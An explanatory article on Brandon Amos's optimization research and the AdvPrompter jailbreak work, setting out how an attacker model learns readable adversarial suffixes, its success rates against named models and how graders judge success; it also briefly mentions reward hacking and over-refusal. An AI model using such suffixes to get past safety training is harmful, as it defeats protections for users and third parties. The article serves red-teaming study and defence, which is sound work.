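# Brandon Amos on adversarial prompting and optimization methods for language models

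## Brandon Amos's career and stated views on language-model safety

Brandon Amos is a machine-learning researcher in New York City who works mainly on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option among many. Since 2023 Amos has applied it to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Three of the resulting papers, co-written at Meta, deal with attacks on these models. AdvPrompter and AdvPrefix are about finding inputs that make a language model misbehave, and AdvGame is about training models to withstand such inputs. Amos and the co-authors treat the search for a harmful input as an optimization problem that a second model can learn to solve. A developer can then use the solutions to harden the model under attack.

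Brandon Amos earned a bachelor's degree at Virginia Tech, then a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2019 with Zico Kolter as adviser, according to a CV from October 2025 (Amos, 2025). In 2013, about a decade before the language-model work, Amos published a paper on using machine learning to detect malicious Android software. Amos worked on mobile systems for the first two years at Carnegie Mellon and began working with Kolter on optimization in 2016. The thesis was about neural networks that contain an optimization problem as one of their parts, such as OptNet (2017). Amos was a research scientist at Meta from 2019 to 2025, and in 2023 published a tutorial on amortized optimization, in which a model learns to predict the solutions of many similar problems instead of solving each from scratch. In *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents*, a talk from autumn 2025, Amos (2025)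 classifies the attacks on language models under both amortization and the improvement of language models.

Kolter later worked on the same problem. Andy Zou and colleagues, including Kolter but not Amos, developed GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the 2023 attack that the AdvPrompter team compared with its own method.

Meta is the latest employer on Amos's October 2025 CV. A copy of Amos's homepage last updated on 29 December 2025 lists the next post as member of technical staff in post-training at Reflection AI. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, describes Reflection as a New York company with deals with several US government agencies. On 16 October 2026 it released Beam's weights, the numbers that make up the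 trained model. Beam has 501 billion of them, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Amos now works at the stage of development where a company would use attack prompts to make a model more resistant to attack, although neither the homepage nor the slides of a 2026 talk describe any such work at Reflection.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

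A model trained only to predict text will answer almost anything. *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial from which Amos borrows several slides, gives the example of a model that starts writing a recipe when asked how to make a Molotov cocktail. Developers therefore add safety training, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, until the model declines such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the safety-trained model to comply anyway.

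In the tutorial's example, the attacker leaves the question unchanged and adds broken words and stray punctuation after it, and the model then gives the recipe. Text that an attacker adds after a request for this purpose is called an adversarial suffix. A human reader would see no argument or disguise in this one, only noise, and a filter can catch it for the same reason. The filter computes the prompt's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and blocks any prompt that scores too high. The AdvPrompter team therefore set out to produce suffixes that read like ordinary language.

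Red-teaming a system means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The system under attack is the target model, and a second language model trained to write the prompts is the attacker model. The difficulty depends a good deal on access. Fu and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target's exact implementation, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, with partial access in between. A company that publishes a model's weights, as Reflection did with Beam, gives everyone white-box access to it.

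The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR@k. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, make k attempts at each, and count the share of requests for which at least one attempt works:

ASR@k = (requests with at least one success in k attempts) ÷ (all requests)

ASR@k depends heavily on k. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, ASR@k is, on average, 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@10 is about 65% for the same model. Real attempts are not independent and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is only a guide. But it explains why rates at one attempt and ten attempts are not comparable, and why a low ASR@1 is little reassurance if attackers can easily try again. The score also depends on who or what judges whether an attempt succeeded, a problem that AdvPrefix takes up.

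### The case for searching for bad prompts

Amos has stated views on language-model safety mostly in talks. The fullest early statement is a 2025 presentation at the University of Southern California on *AdvPrompter*, a paper by Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues. The title slide lists all five co-authors, but Amos repeated the central claims that autumn in a talk credited to Amos alone, so they can reasonably be treated as Amos's own.

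The argument starts from a defect in the models, which can give very different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing. In the abstract of *On LLM prompt optimization and amortization* (2024), written for a seminar on machine learning and combinatorial optimization, Amos gave a harmless example: adding the words "let's think step by step" can significantly improve a model's results on some classification tasks. If that phrase can raise accuracy, another may stop a model from refusing a request. A model without the defect would be invariant to prompts, meaning that it would return the same response to any two prompts with the same meaning. Amos grants that models may become invariant someday but says they are not today.

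Because the wording of a prompt matters for now, Amos advises searching for the wordings that matter instead of waiting for someone to stumble on them. There are too many to try by hand. An addition of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 100,000, can take about 10^100 forms, so Amos wants an algorithm to do the search. Whoever runs it gives the prompts it finds to the model's provider, the provider builds a more robust model, and the search begins again on the new model. If defenders don't search, the same prompts remain for attackers to find.

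This loop is not specific to safety. Amos draws it twice on the slides, once with an optimizer and a provider who want better answers, and once with an attacker and a defender. The abstract of *On prompt optimization and coding agents* (2026) describes the general method, which is to measure the objective, optimize the prompt, and then build the gain back into the base model. Amos presents it as a way to advance both capabilities and alignment (getting models to act on human values and preferences). In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop abstract, *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents*, Amos had already called alignment a major challenge, alongside the more mundane one of getting information out of a model.

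The case has two weak points. The loop makes models safer only if the provider receives the prompts and acts on them, and the same search works just as well for someone who reports nothing. The harder problem is that training on the prompts a search finds must also protect against the far larger number it misses. Fu and colleagues trace jailbreaks back to doctored images, such as a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds a little noise, and describe the weakness as apparently fundamental to neural networks and unsolved after a decade of study. If they are right, "someday" could be a long way off, which would make the search more urgent but a lasting repair less likely.

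Amos has become more definite about using adversarial prompts to improve models. In slides from 2025, Amos hoped that "one day" a newer model would benefit from the prompts. In *On prompt optimization and coding agents* (2026), Amos tells the audience to improve the model with the result. By then AdvGame existed, and Amos could present it as a step towards better defences.

### Why attacks matter

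On the 2025 slides, Amos quotes Fu and colleagues, who argue that adversarial attacks "are not really about information extraction". They were answering the objection that dangerous instructions are already on the web, which they put as "Can't we simply google it?" An attack pushes a model towards malign behaviour. The model may reveal harmful information, but it may also do things a search engine doesn't do on request, such as adopting a harmful tone with a vulnerable user, for example by encouraging self-harm, or writing propaganda. The tutorial also includes cases where the attack harms someone other than the person typing. In one, a model that screens job applicants rejects a poor résumé, then recommends hiring the same applicant once an adversarial suffix is added to it. In another, a coding model writes software with a deliberate security flaw that someone can exploit later.

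This is a good answer to the objection, though the slogan overstates it. The tutorial's own list of malign behaviours begins with revealing harmful information, and another of its examples, a medical model that leaks patients' records, is plainly extraction. Amos kept the slogan in the autumn 2025 talk but left it out in 2026. The newer slide is instead organized by type of system: models should not reveal false or harmful information, coding agents should not run malicious commands or write malicious code, and medical models should not leak private health records or misinform.

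Amos's reasons for studying attacks changed between versions of the talk, but the sample requests did not. In each version, they are requests for a virus to destroy a city's power grid, a convincing death threat and instructions for destroying humanity, all of which a user might type into a chat window. Amos's reasons therefore extend beyond the attacks in the examples. The 2026 list of next steps includes prompt optimization "for attacks and capability" for coding agents.

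### What a model should refuse

At the end of the 2025 AdvPrompter talk, Amos lists the decisions that go into any search of this kind. The first, numbered zero, is "policy choices (what should be enforced??)". The others are the objective (which responses count as better or worse for the attacker), the constraints on the prompt (such as readability), and how to use the result.

The numbering matters because someone has to decide what counts as a failure before an optimizer can search for it. An optimizer searches for a prompt that produces a death threat in the same way as one that produces a summary of a crime novel, and nothing in the mathematics marks only the first as a failure. If that decision is bad, a more powerful search makes matters worse. A developer who counts every answer about drug doses as a breach, and trains the model against all the prompts that elicit one, ends up with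 a model that is useless to a nurse. Amos does not say who should decide or what they should choose. The autumn version reworded the item but left it as a question: "what tasks are important, what should be enforced?"

Amos addressed the subject more directly in a guest lecture at Cornell Tech, where Amos had co-taught applied machine learning the year before. In the slides, *Language model alignment and tool use*, Amos (2025) describes an endless stream of errors, including harmful information, adversarial attacks, invented facts, bias and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). Amos asks whether these faults can be provably fixed or are a fundamental limitation, and answers that "none of this is well-understood". Amos advises students to concentrate on products in which users' feedback can correct the model.

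The same lecture covers the standard remedy, in which developers adjust a model's parameters θ to maximize the average reward r(x, f_θ(x)) over prompts x, where f_θ(x) is the model's response and r scores how good it is. The score may come from people, a model of people's preferences, or an automatic check. Amos tells students that such methods help but can cause new problems, and that alignment is "far from solved". One such problem is reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This matters when training a model to resist attacks, because a model that refused every prompt would do perfectly on a reward that only penalized harmful answers.

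Amos also complains that these methods serve only the average preference. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, a developer who pools their votes into a single reward gets a model that is blunt with everybody and ignores what the 40% prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 paper by Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues including Amos, addresses this problem. The team surveyed people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the responses of 21 leading language models. This hampers the usual way of collecting data, because raters who must choose between near-identical answers cannot express a disagreement. The team therefore generated deliberately varied answers, gathered almost 200,000 comparisons between them, and released these as the Community Alignment dataset. The dataset records whose preferences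 differ and how, so although developers must still decide which preferences a model should follow, that choice is harder to overlook.

Amos takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or pausing development in these talks, the CV or the homepage. The request for instructions to destroy humanity is a test prompt and is not evidence of a view about extinction. On the homepage, Amos describes the attack papers as work "to improve safety and alignment".

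### Who wrote what

Amos is a coauthor of all three attack papers but first author of none. AdvPrompter lists Anselm Paulus, Arman Zharmagambetov, Chuan Guo, Amos and Yuandong Tian, in that order. Paulus and Zharmagambetov are marked as equal first authors, and a second mark pairs Amos with Tian at the end of the list, where machine-learning papers usually place the senior researchers who guided a project. Amos's CV is consistent with that role, since it lists Paulus among Amos's interns and students, as a visitor to Meta from the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen in 2023 and 2024. On AdvPrefix, Amos is second of five, after Sicheng Zhu and before Tian, Guo and Ivan Evtimov. On AdvGame (formally *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*), Amos is third of seven, with Paulus first and Zharmagambetov last. Amos is fifth of fourteen on the Community Alignment paper.

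Very little can be inferred about Amos's contribution from a middle position in an author list. It would be wrong to credit Amos alone with an experiment, result or phrase from any of these papers, or to treat a caveat in one of them as a personal admission. Slightly more can be inferred for AdvPrompter, because Amos is joint last author, which normally implies helping to direct the project. Amos has also repeatedly described AdvPrompter in talks as a case of amortized optimization, using the definitions from the 2023 tutorial, which Amos wrote alone.

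## Differentiable and amortized optimization

The attack papers rely mostly on amortized optimization. Amos's earlier work on differentiable optimization, which puts the optimization problem inside the network, shows more clearly how gradients help a search. They help much less when the search is over text.

### An optimization problem as a layer

An ordinary layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to the result. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, designed a layer that instead solves a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

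minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

The solution z is the layer's output. The other letters are matrices and vectors that define the problem, and each can be a learned weight or depend on the previous layer. Q must be positive semidefinite, which means the objective never curves downwards. The layer is appealing because its output satisfies the constraints for every input, up to numerical precision, while an ordinary network can at best learn to satisfy them most of the time.

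A network learns by gradient descent, so training needs the derivative of the output with respect to everything that defines the problem. No general formula for the solution exists to differentiate. One way round this is unrolling, which means recording every step of the solver and differentiating through the whole chain, but this takes a lot of memory and computing. Amos and Kolter differentiate the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions instead. These equations and inequalities hold at the solution whichever method found it:

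- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
- Az = b and Gz ≤ h
- λ ≥ 0, and λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every i

The multipliers ν and λ measure how strongly each constraint affects the optimal objective value. By the last line, an inequality's multiplier can be nonzero only when the inequality holds with equality. If the problem changes slightly, the conditions must still hold at the new solution, so differentiating them gives a set of linear equations for the change in z.

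A problem with one variable shows the method at work. Take an input x and an output y, and minimize ½y² − xy subject to y ≤ 1. Without the constraint the solution would be y = x, so with it the solution is min(x, 1). The KKT equations are y − x + λ = 0 and λ(y − 1) = 0, and differentiating them gives

dy − dx + dλ = 0 and λ dy + (y − 1) dλ = 0

At x = 0.5 the solution is y = 0.5 with λ = 0. The second equation forces dλ to be zero, so dy = dx and the gradient is 1. At x = 2 the solution is y = 1 with λ = 1. The second equation forces dy to be zero, so the gradient is 0, because the constraint keeps y at 1 when x changes slightly. At exactly x = 1 the solution has a kink and the equations don't determine dy. Amos and Kolter prove that such points are negligibly rare if Q is positive definite and the rows of A are independent.

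Amos and Kolter's main demonstration was Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. They trained on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions, tested on 1,000 others, and did not give the model the rules. The layer was a generic quadratic program that took the puzzle as q and had to learn A and b, in effect learning the rules as equations. A network of ten convolutional layers (a standard design for grids and images) fitted the training puzzles but did poorly on new ones. The OptNet model learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and did much better on unseen puzzles. They plot the error rates but don't state a final accuracy. They knew in advance that a linear program approximates Sudoku well, so the experiment shows how much the right kind of layer helps when there is good reason to choose it.

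In their experiment on removing noise from signals, a layer trained from a random start had a test error of 53.3, compared with 29.8 for a plain network and 16.5 for a standard convex method with no learning. When they started the layer from the standard method's matrix and tuned it, the error fell to 14.4, so training improved a good formulation but did not produce one from a random start.

It is also slow. The time to solve the problem exactly grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, compared with the square for an ordinary layer, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit below 1,000 dimensions. They wrote a solver that handles many problems at once on a graphics processor. It took 0.18 seconds for 128 problems with 100 variables each, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 26 times as long, partly because of the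 hardware. Computing the gradients then takes almost no extra time, because the solver has already done the hard part of the linear algebra.

### Beyond quadratic programs

Two later papers extended the idea to more kinds of problems. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018), Amos and four co-authors applied it to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again. These problems are usually non-convex, so a solver works through a series of convex approximations until the plan stops changing. At that fixed point, differentiating the last approximation gives the exact gradient and takes one extra backward pass. On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the team recovered an expert controller's cost function and its model of the system from the expert's actions alone, with much less data than a generic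 network needed. If the controller stops before it reaches a fixed point, or none exists, the gradients are usually wrong, and this often happens when a neural network models the system. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses the technique to choose actions in vehicle control, and reports that even a fast new solver takes more computation than a plain network's forward pass.

The other obstacle was that users had to rewrite each problem by hand in a rigid standard form. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, removed that step with software called cvxpylayers. The user writes a convex problem in something close to ordinary mathematical notation, and the software translates it into a standard form, solves it and translates the answer back. Both translations are affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so they are easy to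 differentiate, and only the solver step requires differentiating the KKT conditions. The software handles a far larger class of problems than quadratic programs.

Large problems still required a lot of computation. In *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, which Amos coauthored, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2025) avoid the large KKT matrix by solving two problems and comparing the solutions. They solve the original problem, then fix the tight constraints, add a small multiple δ of the incoming gradient to the objective, and solve again. In the one-variable example with an incoming gradient of 1, the second solution at x = 0.5 is 0.5 − δ, and dividing the shift of δ by δ gives the correct gradient of 1. At x = 2, the tight constraint holds y at 1, so the solution doesn't shift and the gradient is 0.

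The result is approximate, and the guarantee assumes that the method identifies the tight constraints correctly. But the method works with any solver, and its memory use hardly grows with problem size, whereas cvxpylayers ran out of memory at 1,000 variables. On full 9×9 Sudoku, with 729 variables, training converged as well as with exact gradients. Its speed advantage varies, and on this task the version specialized for quadratic programs was only about as fast as OptNet's own solver.

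### Predicting the solution

All these layers still solve a problem every time the network runs. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) considers what to do when the problems resemble one another. The general form is

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

where x is the context, meaning whatever varies from one problem to the next, and f is the objective. An amortized method trains a model ŷ_θ(x), with parameters θ, to output something close to y*(x). The name comes from spreading a cost: training is expensive, but each later prediction is cheap. Amos illustrates the gain with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and regenerate images and must solve a small optimization problem for each image. The predictor handled 1,024 of these problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

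Amos distinguishes two main ways to train the predictor. One uses a regression loss, the average squared distance between the prediction and a known solution, ‖ŷ_θ(x) − y*(x)‖². Training with it doesn't require evaluating the objective f or its derivatives, which helps when f is slow to evaluate, and the known solutions give the model information about the global optimum. But those solutions must be computed beforehand. The loss can also work poorly when a problem has several solutions. If −1 and 1 are equally good answers and the training data contain both, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which may be a terrible answer.

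The objective-based loss is the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x), the score of the prediction itself. It requires no solved examples and works even when a problem has several equally good solutions. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), by Amos and three co-authors, uses it for that reason to predict solutions across many transport problems. However, training usually needs the gradient of f, and it can settle in a poor local minimum because it only uses information near the current prediction.

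The earlier example shows how a prediction falls short. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, ŷ = θx, and the training data are the two solutions already found, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 2. Least squares gives

θ = (0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ (0.5² + 2²) = 2.25 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 0.53

and the predictions are 0.26 and 1.06. The second breaks the constraint y ≤ 1. Clipping it to 1 repairs it completely, but does nothing for the first, which satisfies the constraint and is still only about half of what it should be. A prediction can thus be permissible without being good.

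The objective-based loss would do better here. Without the constraint, it gives θ = 1, and clipping the predictions of 0.5 and 2 then gives both solutions exactly. This works because the true solution happens to be a clipped straight line. In a realistic problem, nobody knows the shape of the solution in advance, and a model of limited size will get some of it wrong whichever loss it is trained with.

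A solver can reduce the prediction's remaining error. Starting from the prediction of 0.26, gradient descent with a step size of ½ moves to 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47, halving the error each time. Starting from zero would have taken about one more step, so the prediction saves little here, but it can save many steps when a solver would otherwise need thousands. Amos calls this warm-starting when the model learns only the initial guess. In a semi-amortized model, the solver's steps are part of the model, so training also accounts for how those steps will change the guess.

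Amos writes that amortization "does *not* magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems". It works best when a conventional method can already solve a single instance reasonably well, the instances are similar, and some error in the answers is acceptable. Otherwise, training the predictor may take more computation than it saves. The predictor can also be less accurate on problems that differ from those it was trained on. In many settings, a user can detect a bad prediction by checking its score or the optimality conditions, and then use a slower solver instead.

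### Convex networks and optimal transport

A solver that finishes a prediction can get stuck in a local minimum if the objective is non-convex. When the objective is itself a neural network, its designer can rule this out. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, restrict a network so that its output is a convex function of its input y. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢy + bᵢ)

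where the weights W on earlier layers must be non-negative and the function g must be convex and non-decreasing. The common ReLU function, max(0, t), qualifies. The proof goes layer by layer. A non-negative weighted sum of convex functions is convex, adding a linear function of y keeps it convex, and so does applying g. The weights V on the direct connections from the input can have either sign, which gives back some of the flexibility that the restriction on W takes away.

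A negative weight in W can make the output non-convex. For example, max(0, y) + max(0, −y) equals |y|, which is convex, but max(0, y) − max(0, y − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is not. The convexity guarantee covers only the search over inputs, and training the weights remains a non-convex problem. Engineers still use these networks, for example to replace functions that are slow to compute inside larger optimization problems. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) covers this use.

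Optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost, makes a natural application. When the cost is squared distance, the best map is, under general conditions, the gradient of a convex function f. Several groups therefore represented f with an input convex network. Training it requires the convex conjugate

f*(y) = max over x of ⟨x, y⟩ − f(x)

which is a fresh optimization problem for every sampled point y at every training step. Many researchers considered exact solutions too slow and used predictions alone, but these could make training diverge. A poor prediction makes the training objective look better than it is, and the network then learns to exploit the error.

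Amos (2022), in *On amortizing convex conjugates for optimal transport*, combined the two: a model predicts the maximizing x, and a standard solver refines it before the network learns from it. The refinement often took less than a tenth of a second for 1,024 points. Amos tested the method on a benchmark with known optimal maps. The error is the squared distance from the true map as a percentage of the target's variance, so lower is better. These are the lowest average errors for some of the dimensions:

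| Dimensions | Best earlier method | Refined, input convex network | Refined, unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 1.99 | 0.59 |

The paper's text gives an improvement of 1.8 to 4.4 times, but dividing the best earlier error by the best new one gives about 1.4 to 4.4 times across all eight dimensions tested. On three face-image tasks, the error roughly halved.

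The clearest evidence that refinement helps comes from comparing the same networks with and without it. In 256 dimensions, an input convex network trained with the objective-based loss had an error above 100% without a solver and about 2% with one. With the solver, it hardly mattered whether the predictor was trained with the regression or the objective-based loss. The unrestricted network usually gave a better map than the input convex one, even though it does not guarantee convexity. Refinement did not make training reliable in general, and Amos reports that a small change to the activation function or the initial learning rate could stop every method from converging.

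### When the variable is text

All of this work optimizes continuous variables, which a solver can change by a tiny amount to test whether the objective improves. Prompts are made of discrete tokens with no valid values in between, so a solver can't adjust them this way. Amos left discrete problems out of the tutorial because learning from derivatives is often impossible for them.

The one-variable example shows why when y is restricted to 0 or 1. At x = 0.4 and y = 0, the gradient of ½y² − xy with respect to y is −0.4, which suggests that moving to y = 1 would lower the objective by 0.4, but the move raises it by 0.1. The nearest alternative is too far away for the slope at the current point to be a reliable guide. The gradient of the solution with respect to x doesn't help either, because the best y is 0 for every x below 0.5 and 1 for every x above it, so the derivative is zero everywhere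 except at the jump.

Sudoku is discrete, like prompts, but OptNet could treat each cell as a mixture of digits and pick the digit with the most weight at the end. A mixture of words is harder to round, because replacing it with the most heavily weighted word may change what the target model does. An attacker can still use gradients to find promising substitutions, but then has to test them on the target model.

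Amortization is easier to apply to language models. It needs a family of similar problems, a way to score answers, and a model that can produce them, which for text can be a language model. AdvPrompter fits the definition, with the harmful request as the context x and the adversarial suffix as the predicted solution y. The regression loss is especially convenient for text because it doesn't use the objective's derivative, but a separate search must first find good suffixes for the model to imitate.

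## How AdvPrompter and AdvPrefix find jailbreaks, and what counts as success

AdvPrompter is an attacker model that generates an adversarial suffix for a harmful request in a second or two, whereas older methods run a new search for every suffix. The AdvPrompter success rates and timings below come from the text Paulus and colleagues posted in April 2024.

### How the attacker model learns

A good suffix q for a request x makes the target model start a compliant answer y, and it also reads like ordinary text. Paulus and colleagues put both aims into one loss to minimize:

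L(x, q, y) = −Σₜ (1/t) log p_target(yₜ | x, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − λ Σₜ log p_base(qₜ | x, q₁…qₜ₋₁)

The first sum is larger when the target model is less likely to begin its answer with y, an affirmative prefix of a few fixed words that agree to the request and restate it. If the target model gives the first token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, and at 50% it adds 0.7. The factor 1/t gives the first token full weight and the second token half that weight, because the first words strongly influence the rest of the answer. The second sum is large when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a low probability, and λ sets the weight of this sum.

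Neither sum measures whether the suffix preserves the meaning of the request, or whether the answer stays harmful after its opening words. Both omissions later caused problems in the measurements.

The attacker model should make this loss small on average over many requests, which is the objective-based form of amortized optimization. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work here, because the suffix is made of discrete tokens and because gradients through a long generated text are unstable. The team tried reinforcement learning too, with poor results. They settled on alternating between two steps:

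1. **Search.** For each training request, the algorithm builds a suffix one token at a time. The attacker model proposes candidates for the next token, and the algorithm computes the loss for each one. It keeps several promising partial suffixes, since the token that looks best now may lead nowhere.
2. **Fit.** The team fine-tunes the attacker model to make the suffixes from the search more likely, giving priority to those that worked and had a low loss.

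A better attacker model proposes better candidates, so the next search finds better suffixes for the model to learn from. Early in training, the search does worse than AutoDAN, an older method, but later it does as well or better. The fitting step is a form of regression, but it avoids averaging two good solutions into a bad one because a language model outputs probabilities, so it can learn two quite different suffixes for the same request.

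AutoDAN also builds readable text token by token, but it uses the target model's gradients to decide which tokens to try. GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacements for tokens in an existing suffix, then tests them, without regard for readability. AdvPrompter gets its candidates from the attacker model, so it needs only the target model's probability of the affirmative prefix after each candidate. Paulus and colleagues call this gray-box access. They conclude that gradients are not crucial, especially for readable suffixes, because readability already rules out most tokens. The search also scores about 40 times fewer candidates per token than AutoDAN. An attacker who sees only a service's text output can't train against it directly, and has to train on another model and hope the suffixes transfer.

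### Results on AdvBench

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests, each with an affirmative prefix. The team used 60% of them for training, 20% for validation and 20% (104 requests) for testing. For GCG and AutoDAN, the table shows results for the universal version, which uses one suffix for every request. In the warm-start version of AdvPrompter, the team first trains the attacker model on suffixes aimed at jailbreaking Vicuna-13b, then trains it against the target model.

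| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7b | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
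| Pythia-12b | 100 / 80.3 | 100 / 84.6 | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / 96.4 |

*Test ASR@10 / ASR@1, in percent, April 2024, by keyword check.*

With ten attempts, one of the two AdvPrompter versions leads on three of the six target models and ties on Pythia. With one attempt, one of them again leads on three, but AutoDAN succeeds almost twice as often on Vicuna-7b. AdvPrompter's lead is clearest on Llama2-7b-chat, which had the most thorough safety training of the six. That lead depends on the warm start, because AdvPrompter's success rate is only 7.7% without it.

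Many of the successes come from retrying. If every attempt on Vicuna-7b had an independent 33.4% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, so the measured 87.5% means some requests are much harder than others. As a control, the team had Llama 2 write suffixes without any attack training. Its success rate also rose with the number of attempts, so varied additions to a request help somewhat even without optimization.

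The table leaves out the individual versions of GCG and AutoDAN, which run a separate search for each request. On the training requests for Vicuna-7b, individual GCG succeeded 99.1% of the time with one suffix per request, compared with 56.7% for AdvPrompter at one attempt. Paulus and colleagues left these searches out of the test because their suffixes don't generalize to new requests. But an attacker who is interested in only one request and has the target model's weights can run the search on that request. AdvPrompter gives up some accuracy for speed, as amortized methods usually do.

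AdvPrompter's suffixes are far more readable. On Vicuna-7b, their perplexity was about 12, compared with 76 for AutoDAN and about 91,000 for GCG. The team computed perplexity with Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that considered every token equally likely would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. GCG's suffixes have a higher perplexity than that, and a filter can block them easily. On Llama2-7b-chat, AdvPrompter's perplexity was 87. The warm start made its suffixes there more successful but less natural, with a perplexity of 159.

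### What the speed costs

According to its 2024 abstract, AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier methods, but that figure excludes training time. For a target model with 7 billion parameters, training took 16 hours and 12 minutes (972 minutes) on average, while an older method took 21 to 23 minutes to search for a single prompt. On equal hardware, AdvPrompter's total time, including training, therefore becomes shorter after roughly 42 to 47 prompts, or about five requests at ten prompts each.

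A universal suffix took 5.6 to 6 hours to find and can be reused without further optimization, so an attacker satisfied with one would need about a third of the time it takes to train AdvPrompter. Finding ten would take 56 to 60 hours. AdvPrompter therefore saves time mainly for someone who wants many different prompts, such as a developer collecting training data.

The attacker model can also speed up a search instead of replacing it. When AdvPrompter proposed the candidates in AutoDAN's individual search, the search ran about ten times faster with similar or better success. Combining prediction with refinement also worked well in Amos's research on optimal transport, though here the prediction guides each step of the search rather than only supplying its starting point.

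### Transfer and the later version

To test attacks on models they could not inspect, the team trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13b and sent the resulting prompts to other models, including 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On both OpenAI models, AdvPrompter did better than any of the older methods with one attempt, and its lead grew with ten attempts. Llama2-7b-chat again resisted best. Paulus and colleagues attribute AdvPrompter's advantage to adapting each suffix to its request, which a universal suffix can't do. That is plausible, but AdvPrompter's suffixes are also more readable than the others, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

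AdvPrompter's 2024 abstract called its AdvBench results "state-of-the-art". The version that Paulus and colleagues published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls the results "highly competitive" and covers a second benchmark, HarmBench. The milder phrase fits the 2024 table better. The second benchmark is a standard test meant to make attacks comparable. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that earlier papers had used such different set-ups, and had compared the same methods so rarely, that nobody could rank the attacks.

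### Keyword checks and stricter graders

The rates in the table come from a keyword check, which counts an attack as a success unless the response contains a typical refusal phrase. Paulus and colleagues show it failing in both directions. One response began with an apology but then gave the harmful content, and the check counted it as a refusal. In another case, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a request for material about recognizing it, and the check counted the target model's harmless response as a success.

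The team therefore regraded some of the results with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4 reads the request and the response and gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer written as a story or joke gets about 0.5.

| Target model and attempts | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, one attempt | 33.4 → 22.7 | 63.2 → 51.7 | 36.7 → 46.0 |
| Vicuna-7b, ten attempts | 87.5 → 72.8 | 84.9 → 71.7 | 82.7 → 69.0 |
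| Mistral-7b, one attempt | 54.3 → 35.1 | 51.9 → 23.4 | 46.2 → 41.4 |
| Mistral-7b, ten attempts | 96.1 → 85.5 | 86.5 → 71.3 | 99.0 → 89.3 |

*Keyword check → StrongREJECT, in percent. The StrongREJECT figures average the best score for each request, so they are not strictly shares of successes.*

Paulus and colleagues write that the stricter grader, StrongREJECT, leaves the order of the methods unchanged. This is true for ten attempts, but not for one attempt on Mistral-7b, where AdvPrompter ranks first by keywords and GCG ranks first by StrongREJECT. On Vicuna-7b with one attempt, switching to StrongREJECT raises GCG's score from 36.7 to 46.0 and lowers AdvPrompter's by about a third. The keyword check therefore overstated AdvPrompter's performance relative to GCG on these two models at one attempt.

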